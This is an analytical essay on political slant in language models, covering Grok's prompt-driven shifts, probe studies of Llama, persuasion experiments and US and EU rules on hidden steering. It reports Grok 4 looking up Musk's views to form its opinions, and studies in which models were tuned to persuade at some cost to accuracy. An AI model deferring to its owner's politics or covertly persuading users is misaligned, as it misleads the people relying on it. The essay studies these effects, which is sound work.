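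In May, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose. With the July 6 prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by July 11 the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

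The Decoder reports that the Times also tested a business version that ran without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant in the public version. They also moved a third of the answers to the left, which xAI presumably did not intend. But because the Times varied only the prompts, its results don't measure the effect of training.

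Web search can also slant a model's answers. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none. Because xAI had made it, the model then searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the system prompt to stop this. The opinions came from the web, but the tendency to look up the owner's views may have come from training.

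At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races of the Convovo test with web search switched off. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the candidates' names. It picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined in five. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in its weights (parameters), while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds.

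The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, although the test can't show whether the lean came from pretraining or post-training. Three choices are too few to establish that Grok leans Democratic, since a model without any lean would pick three Democrats in a row one time in eight. A refusal doesn't show that a model is neutral either.

Even if Grok favours Republicans only when it has search results, its training may influence how it searches. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy more often than GPT did, and healthcare and abortion less often. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. Training could have caused these preferences, but so could hidden instructions. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove.

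Material available online can also give a model a slant that no provider chose. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models the profiles of invented Japanese voters and asked which party each voter should support. When a voter held left-leaning positions, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information available online.

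For Grok, the published tests show that prompts moved its answers in 2025 and that its preference for Republican candidates in 2026 depended on search. They don't rule out an effect from xAI's post-training, nor do they show that it had the effect the tutors' instructions would suggest. The Decoder infers deliberate intervention from the Post's test, in which Grok took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights that matches Musk's. One matching answer is weak evidence, and it could reflect post-training, pretraining data or text that xAI adds to requests.

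A better test would compare Grok checkpoints from before and after preference training, using the same questions, no added text and no search. Only xAI could currently run it.

### Partisan structure that remains after training

Researchers can make such comparisons with open-weight models and can also examine their internals. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, which was only pretrained, and the Instruct model, which was also post-trained. Tam attributes the differences to RLHF, although they also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

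Tam started with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At the 18th of its 32 layers, the Instruct model represents each tweet as a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, scored a randomly chosen tweet by a Republican higher than a randomly chosen tweet by a Democrat about 94% of the time. The probe's weights define a partisan direction inside the model. Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured where each sentence fell along this direction.

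The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and its text argued for both political sides, calling abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct model's scores ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39, and it described several perspectives on each political subject. In this case, post-training seems to have replaced partisan text from both sides with balanced text, rather than moving the model from one side to the other.

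Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity down into recurring features. Five corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. Some of these five were active in the base model, but none was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. When Tam added two of the features while the models were writing, the base model's text changed. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the Instruct model still described them neutrally.

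The partisan direction remained in the Instruct model, however. When Tam amplified the whole direction in earlier work, the model reversed its stances and invented political authorities. Tam therefore concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's ordinary output without removing it, and that the model's neutrality could break down if something reconnected them. A conversation that reveals the user's party might do this. ChatGPT's small shift toward its users' parties would fit this idea, but nobody has examined whether it has the same internal cause.

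The study is limited to one small model from 2024. Its probe was fitted to the Instruct model's activity, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship accurately. Adding a feature changed both models' partisan scores equally, which Tam presents as a finding, but the changes had to be equal because they depend only on the feature added and the probe's weights.

Tam's results also show that an investigator who relies only on a score read from a model's weights can mistake a writing style for a political lean. The Instruct model's average score was 0.17, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. About two-thirds of that score came from a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used to build the autoencoder. Most of the features' contribution came from a single feature that responds to formal, numbered text, a style more common in the Republican tweets.

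The study may also help explain why forced-choice tests find more slant than open questions do. A model that has learned to list arguments on both sides can't do so when it has to agree or disagree, so any remaining slant determines its answer. Both kinds of test are useful, but training a model only to sound balanced may improve its results on open questions without changing its forced choices.

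### What each kind of access can establish

An investigator with more access can rule out more causes. Suppose a model supports rent control in 80% of its answers without a system prompt or search. If earlier checkpoints supported it in 50% of answers after pretraining and 52% after supervised fine-tuning, most of the shift happened after supervised fine-tuning. The investigator can then count how many of the chosen answers in the preference pairs take each side. To prove that those pairs caused the shift, the investigator would have to repeat the training with the pairs removed or their labels reversed, and find that the shift disappears.

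Even a successful experiment of this kind would not show whether the provider intended the slant, because the annotators might have favoured rent control without being told to. Proving intent requires evidence of what people at the company knew and wanted. An explicit written order to favour one side would prove that someone intended to steer the judgements, but an instruction to reward answers that discuss current tenants could produce the same slant for an innocent reason.

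| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Can it prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The size of a slant under the tested conditions, and whether it persists without search or a system prompt where the provider allows this | Whether a persistent slant comes from pretraining or post-training | No |
| Weights | How the model answers without the provider's filters or hidden text, and whether it contains partisan structure | When the slant arose, and whether the structure affects ordinary answers | No |
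| Earlier checkpoints | The training stage at which the stance changed | Which choice within that stage changed it | No |
| Training data | Which stances the examples and preferences favour and, with repeated training, whether they caused the slant | Why the provider chose that data | Not by itself |
| Guidelines | What the provider asked annotators or an AI judge to reward | Whether they complied, and whether the model changed as a result | Only if they explicitly order favouritism; neutral wording can't rule it out |

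## What a slanted model does to the people who use it

A model's answers can be clearly slanted without changing what its users think or do. None of the main experiments on this question trained a slant into a model and then measured its users' opinions. Researchers either tested released models with whatever slant they already had, or prompted a model to take a side. The tests of released models come closest to testing a trained slant, because the slant is in those models' parameters.

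### Conversations with unaltered models

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters for *Hidden Persuaders* when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected presidential candidates. Of these, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about the candidates' policies. The other 240 wrote their own thoughts on political questions. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in their responses.

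Each voter divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The gain relative to the control group was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Biden's lead in the sample grew more, from 0.7% to 4.6%, because this measure counts anyone who moves from 50 points to 51 as a new Biden voter. About a quarter of the neutral participants moved to Biden's side.

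A less slanted model sometimes had more influence. Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly and moved neutral voters furthest, from 50 points to 57. But it moved Trump supporters only from 6.8 to 7.6, while GPT-4, the least slanted of the three models, moved them from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters complained of left-wing bias and became firmer in their support. A mild slant may therefore influence people who disagree with a model more than an obvious slant does, and detecting it takes a larger test.

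Potter and colleagues could not determine which features of the conversations changed people's minds. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the models' positions, then had voters discuss a policy issue with one of the models. The voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward that model's position.

A model's slant can affect people even when they don't converse with it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read summaries of two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. GPT-4o wrote some of the summaries, and the rest came from Wikipedia. Even GPT-4o's default summaries, written without any political instruction, shifted readers' opinions compared with Wikipedia's.

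### Chatbots with an assigned side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. They randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to one version without mentioning any bias. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the chatbot a plan, discussed it for at least three exchanges and then revised it. The table shows how many percentage points of the budget people moved when the chatbot's slant was opposed to their party.

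| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In the other task, participants asked a chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They usually moved toward the chatbot's side. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved people to the left. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected by it, while those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

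These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary trained slant. The researchers told the chatbot which side to take on specific topics, used an imaginary budget, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a similar experiment with 336 people, also found that chatbots arguing from particular values changed people's choices about defence spending.

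### Using a reward model to choose persuasive answers

Post-training can also change how persuasive a model is, whichever side it takes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In conversations averaging nine minutes, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

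For one treatment, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured the change in the participant's opinion. It learned to predict that change from the conversation up to a given point. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. GPT-4o thus served as a reward model that scored replies by how much they would change the participant's mind, whereas an ordinary reward model scores them by how much annotators would like them.

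The reward model could only select from replies that the persuading model was already likely to produce, and it did not change that model's parameters. Reinforcement learning on the same score might have a larger effect, but the team did not test it.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, two open Llama models | +2.3 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
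| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, same Llama models | +0.3 (within chance) |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.6 |
| Adapting arguments to the individual user | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |

The reward model increased the opinion shift from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. A prompt asking for facts worked about as well as the reward model did with the Llama models, and it required no training. That prompt shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

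Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the largest difference in persuasiveness, which was between two releases of GPT-4o, to OpenAI's post-training. A provider can therefore change a model's influence considerably through routine updates, intentionally or not. In all of these tests, the prompt determined which side the model argued for. Training for persuasiveness would strengthen a slant that came from another source.

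### What happened to accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all conversations, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models, while supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points. The prompt asking for facts lowered accuracy much more. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts.

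False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

A model may change people's beliefs without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with conspiracy theories. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. The effect became much smaller only when the AI had to argue without evidence. If training taught a model to select mostly one side's facts, it might change minds in the same way, though on a policy question readers are more likely to know facts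 that favour the other side.

### Newer models, real actions and fading effects

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at recognising false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the speaker had lied.

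These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the same participants' shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that had not faded after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part.

These experiments measured one or a few conversations, whereas someone may use the same chatbot every day for years. Suppose a user has one equally persuasive conversation a month, and 40% of its effect carries over from each month to the next. If the effects simply add up, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. Nobody has established that they do, and users might stop responding to arguments they have already heard.

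Persuasion can also change what people do. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an increase of more than 10 percentage points in signatures on a real petition. But the effects on behaviour did not correspond to the effects on attitudes, so a shift in opinion is a poor predictor of how many votes would change.

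Evidence from outside paid surveys is scarce. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a trial in Benin, offered university students a chatbot through WhatsApp around the April 2026 presidential election. According to its registration, there is almost no causal evidence on chatbots' political effects. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot based on the official voter guide around the November 2024 referendums. It helped them answer detailed questions about the measures, but the study did not test a slanted model.

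### When users suspect a slant

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with GPT-4.1. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

Disclosing an intention to persuade has had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), this disclosure cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3, while only identifying the source as an AI made no difference. In *Just the Facts*, the same disclosure had no detectable effect. The results may differ because the first experiment concerned policies and the second concerned conspiracy theories, on which the evidence is much more one-sided.

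Distrust may matter more by keeping people from asking chatbots at all. According to Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială*, a study by a foundation of American political consultants found that only 1% of respondents trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, while 27% trusted national news organisations. In Verasight's April 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections*, 63% of American adults were uncomfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

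### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), an October survey of 5,273 people, found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones. Of those who used chatbots this way, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. Use may have been higher in Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 general election. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

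These figures leave out people who come across a slant while doing something else. caucusai (2026) points out in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election* that many voters are likely to read AI-written summaries in Google's search results. A slant can also reach people through writing tools. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* describes experiments in which people's attitudes moved toward the position of an assistant that suggested text as they wrote. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect.

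### Whether small shifts add up

A small effect on each user could change a close election if many people use the same model. Suppose 8% of voters consult one slanted model just before voting, and each becomes 2 percentage points more likely to choose the candidate it is slanted toward over the opponent, roughly the effect Potter and colleagues measured. About 0.16% of all votes would switch sides. Because each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, the margin would change by 0.32 points, which is more than the quarter of a point or so by which Biden won Georgia in 2020.

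This estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone uses the same model and votes as they say they will in a survey. If the conversations took place months before the election and only a seventh of the effect remained, the margin would change by about 0.05 points. The argument from scale therefore holds for very close races, but these numbers are not evidence that a slanted chatbot could decide an ordinary one.

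How far rival models with opposite slants would cancel each other out depends on how many people use each. In February 2026, 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). If these were the only two models, had equally strong and opposite effects on each user, and divided users in that proportion, Grok would cancel about 18% of ChatGPT's effect. Most other popular models have also leaned left in tests, if they leaned at all, so they would offset little of ChatGPT's effect.

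Even if opposing slants cancelled out in the vote total, individual users would not necessarily get a balanced view. People may choose a model that already agrees with them, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses simulations to examine how training on their feedback could push models further apart. This sorting can also increase the total effect on the vote. Potter and colleagues considered a case in which Biden supporters and neutral voters talked to Llama 3, while Trump supporters talked to the less slanted GPT-4. In that part of their sample, Biden went from 0.4% behind to 6.8% ahead.

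Newspapers, campaigns and friends can also counter a slant, particularly in a presidential race, where voters hear about the candidates from many sources. They offer less protection in local races. In *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for lesser offices that get little news coverage. In Pew's October survey, 71% of those using chatbots for election information were checking claims they had heard or read elsewhere. A slanted model could influence which of their other sources these users believe.

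## When steering is legitimate and what the law requires

No provider can avoid influencing how its model answers contested questions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three American groups that campaign for free expression online, argue in a joint comment to a US regulator that nobody can complete post-training without making choices, so there is no unaltered model to return to. Even a provider that never discusses abortion hires annotators who have opinions about it. The questions to settle are which choices a provider may make and what it owes its users.

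### What separates shaping from abuse

Accuracy is the least controversial standard. A provider that trains a model to give false answers about vaccines wrongs its users whatever its motive. But accuracy can't settle disputes about values, and even accurate statements can give a slanted picture. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) adds that many requests, such as those for marriage advice, have no single best answer. Sayyed ran the policy planning office of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, from 2018 to 2021.

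A disclosure standard would let a provider take sides openly, as Gab does with its conservative chatbot Arya. People who know about a slant can compare answers or use a different chatbot. But the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that knowing about a slant doesn't cancel its effect.

A slant is easiest to defend when the user asked for it, for example to practise for a debate. It is harder to defend when an employer chose the model, or when the answer appears above search results without being requested. Choice also depends on disclosure because, as Sayyed notes, rival products don't protect people from a practice that is undisclosed and hard to detect.

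Even a provider that is accurate, open and easy to leave may decide alone how a model with hundreds of millions of users discusses immigration. Some people object to that concentration of influence in itself and want to know who else had a say.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne approaches this question by distinguishing three roles for annotators. In the role of extension, annotators apply the provider's own judgement to cases the provider has no time to decide, and it may overrule them whenever it disagrees. In the role of evidence, they supply independent information about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community believes. An unwelcome verdict then gives the provider a reason to reconsider. In the role of authority, they decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature. Because they represent the public, their verdict gives the provider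 a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong.

Suppose a provider tests 100 members of the public on contested questions and hires the 40 who agree most often with its staff. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the provider wants them to do.

| Role | Verdict on the hand-picked pool | A suitable way to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Acceptable, because agreement with the provider is the qualification | Test candidates against the provider's gold labels |
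| Evidence about facts | Poor, unless agreeing with the staff is a sign of knowledge | Look for expertise in the subject |
| Evidence about public opinion | Unacceptable, because the provider has removed opinions it meant to measure | Draw a representative sample, or find people who judge community views well |
| Authority | Unacceptable, because the 40 do not represent the public | Select people at random or as a representative sample |

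The instructions given to annotators should match their role. Annotators asked which answer best fits company policy are extending the company's judgment, while those asked whether most people would be offended are providing evidence about a community. Annotators asked to weigh helpfulness against harm as the community's representatives are acting as an authority. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that this left them unsure whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own, and suspects that such vagueness explains some of the disagreement among annotators generally.

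A provider does something worse when it misrepresents its annotators' role. If it hires people for their opinions and then announces that "people preferred these answers", it appears to share responsibility for the result while keeping control of it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". OpenAI largely avoided this charge with InstructGPT by disclosing whose preferences the model reflected.

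For political controversies, Coyne recommends the authority role, because reasonable people persistently disagree and the answers affect everyone. Coyne applies this even to whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election, granting that the question has a factual answer but treating refusal as a matter of democratic legitimacy. This is hard to accept without limits, since a representative panel could then vote to have a model withhold an established fact. Coyne does allow limits on such a panel's discretion, and accuracy would be an obvious one.

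The authority role also has practical problems. A representative sample of Americans has no clear right to decide what a model tells people in Kenya. The provider still chooses which answers the panel compares, and that choice can change which answer wins, as the earlier example with refusals and balanced answers showed. Coyne acknowledges that extension has the advantage of making it clear who is responsible. A provider that won't give up control would do better to admit it than to recruit a panel it can overrule.

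Coyne proposes dividing the work. The provider could decide on tone, experts could check facts, and a representative panel could handle political controversy. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgements when they conflict, and Coyne accepts that this raises the question of roles again.

### What the US government asks of models it buys

Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a provider to give the public a say. US rules focus on truthfulness and disclosure, starting with the models the government buys.

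On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The neutrality principle's wording covers any ideology, but the order's examples all come from one side. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out, the examples include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

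The order lets vendors comply by disclosing ideological judgements through the system prompt, specifications or test results. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. Contracts must also make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

The White House budget office followed with memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. It tells agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic items, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that need more can ask about training after pretraining, system prompts and bias tests. This additional information might reveal a slanted set of preferences that a short summary would miss,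 because a summary can easily omit what annotators were told.

Agencies may still learn little about the data. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, complains in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that a lack of reporting requirements leaves agencies unable to inspect training datasets.

### The FTC's theory of deception

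On the same day as the memo, Trump signed a second order, on a national policy framework for AI. It aimed to reduce state regulation and singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The agency responded on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan.

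The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains how the agency applies this test to training. Companies advertise their models as tools designed to give the best answer they can. Consumers believe this, and by one figure the FTC cites, more than 90% of them accept answers without checking. By this reasoning, a company that secretly trains its model to prioritize another objective has misled them.

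The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts. The company's motive makes no difference, so obeying a state law or calming public anger would not excuse it. The theory does not cover ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits.

A provider can avoid liability by telling users what it has done. A notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Steptoe, a law firm, finds little guidance on what wording would satisfy the agency. Moriarty emphasises that the theory covers what companies claim about their models, not the political content of the answers. A company may build a chatbot as progressive or conservative as it likes, as long as it doesn't lead people to expect something else.

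The statement is not final. Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* later reported that the agency had given no date for a final version. The New Republic still described it as a proposal in December. A final version would tell companies how the FTC reads existing law without creating new legal duties, and courts could read the law differently.

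The FTC's argument about state law is its weakest. The agency contends that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 and must give way. But if disclosure prevents deception, as the agency accepts, a company can follow Colorado's rules without deceiving users by telling them it does so. Sayyed and Moriarty both make this objection. Colorado has also replaced the law that prompted the order, although the FTC believes the new version, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, raises many of the same concerns. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate.

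### Arguments over the proposal

Sayyed accepts the core of the theory, which is that a company can deceive people by hiding a material difference between what it promises and what it builds, whatever its motive. But Sayyed objects that the FTC assumes what it should prove. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises about training. The figure on unchecked answers may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about a model's objectives, which the agency could find out with a survey. The FTC's main evidence that companies distort facts is one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

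Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples are one-sided. The FTC warns about hidden objectives such as equity but exempts certain refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. In both cases the user wanted one thing and the provider secretly trained the model to do another. Sayyed argues that the same rule should cover both unless evidence shows that consumers expect the safety limits but not the political ones.

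Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. They compare it to an agency deciding that a newspaper has put ideology ahead of accuracy and must print a permanent warning. They consider this a plain violation of the First Amendment. They add that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

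The comparison with newspapers is strong on the danger of officials judging what is true but weaker on what users expect. Many newspaper readers know their paper's politics, whereas AI companies sell chatbots as general-purpose assistants. The groups reply that providers already advertise different commitments, citing xAI's "truth-seeking" Grok and Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" Claude, but neither phrase would lead a customer to expect a political lean. How the First Amendment applies to training is also unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression, and held that government may not rebalance private speech it considers biased. It did not decide whether choices in training a language model get the same protection.

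As alternatives, the three groups suggest that lawmakers could require factual disclosures, such as standardised summaries of models, training sources and system prompts. A system prompt is an existing text, so publishing it wouldn't force a company to describe its own values. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. However, a published prompt would reveal very little about preference training, because a provider could publish a neutral prompt for a model it had trained to favour one side. Disclosing annotators' guidelines, which are also existing texts, would reveal more about that training.

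FDD supports the proposal and wants it to go further. It suggests that companies that advertise accuracy should keep records of their major data sources and of how they decide what shapes their models' answers. The FTC could then treat these records as support for the advertising claims. Records of preference data would fit this idea well, though FDD is mainly worried about foreign propaganda.

In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of nearly all powerful models, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, are very secular and progressive. He said that without accountability they "will embed their worldview into every search, every chat". According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, Vance called on Congress to pass free speech protections and warned of unprecedented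 censorship under the next Democratic president.

Tests support part of this, since most popular models have leaned left, but a lean is not evidence that companies intended it. The New Republic responds that there is no evidence of companies secretly inserting their politics, and that the best-documented changes to a chatbot's political answers were made at xAI, the company of Elon Musk, the one person Vance exempted. The New York Times' tests of Grok's system prompts support the point about xAI for 2025.

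The magazine also argues that political pressure steers models. In February 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Apple in a letter that favouring or suppressing news articles because of their viewpoint might break the law. Meta added Newsmax, a right-wing outlet, to its AI sources that July, and Apple later included it among the news sources for Siri. Apple hasn't explained the choice, and its list also includes the BBC, CNN and The Guardian, so the timing doesn't prove that the letter caused it.

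This kind of pressure could just as easily affect preference training. A provider worried about it might add a line to its guidelines, or relabel some gold-standard pairs, so that annotators mark down answers an official could call ideological. The model would then reflect the government's preferences though no law required it, and users would be no better informed than if the company had steered the model to suit its own politics. A neutral disclosure rule would cover this too, because the reason for the steering does not matter under the FTC's own theory.

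### What the EU makes providers write down

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, but it doesn't require the model to be politically neutral. The documentation must cover the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. It must also cover where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, and any methods the provider used to detect bias.

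A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in a form. Providers use it to describe, among other things, how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources they used for annotation. Those that sign the code agree to keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security in 2025, so it had to show another way that it met the documentation duties. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of these duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

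Access depends on who is asking:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The full technical documentation, on request and in confidence |
| Companies that build the model into their products | Its capabilities and limits, and the type, origin and curation of its data |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

The public summary covers data from post-training as well as pretraining, but it is meant to describe sources. A reader might learn that a provider bought preference data without learning what the annotators were told to prefer. Even on the confidential form, a provider gives descriptions rather than the guidelines themselves, and might write only that trained staff compared answers for quality. The European Commission can demand further information and test the model. China's annotation standard requires more detailed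 records of the annotators' work.

### A provider that secretly favours one party

Suppose a provider secretly briefs its annotators to prefer answers that favour one political party. If the annotators' role is to extend the provider's own judgement, then under Coyne's framework neither the selection nor the briefing is wrong in itself. The provider does wrong once it presents the result as the public's preference or as independent evidence. Whether this is legal depends on where the provider sells the model and what it has promised.

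| Rules | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| US federal procurement | Stop the steering or make it readily visible to users, if it sells to an agency |
| Section 5, on a traditional reading | Stop making any claim that the briefing contradicts |
| Section 5, on the FTC's proposed reading | Stop the steering or tell users prominently, even if it never claimed to be neutral |
| EU AI Act | Document the design choice and give the record to the authorities on request |

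In the United States, the outcome would probably depend on what the provider had advertised. If it had promised "politically neutral answers", even critics of the FTC's proposal would readily call that deceptive. If it had promised only a helpful assistant, the FTC would have to persuade a court that customers understood this to exclude a hidden party preference. Most people probably would understand it that way, and a survey could test this. None of these rules would force the provider to hire different annotators or retrain the model if it admitted the slant and gave up any contracts that forbade such a slant.

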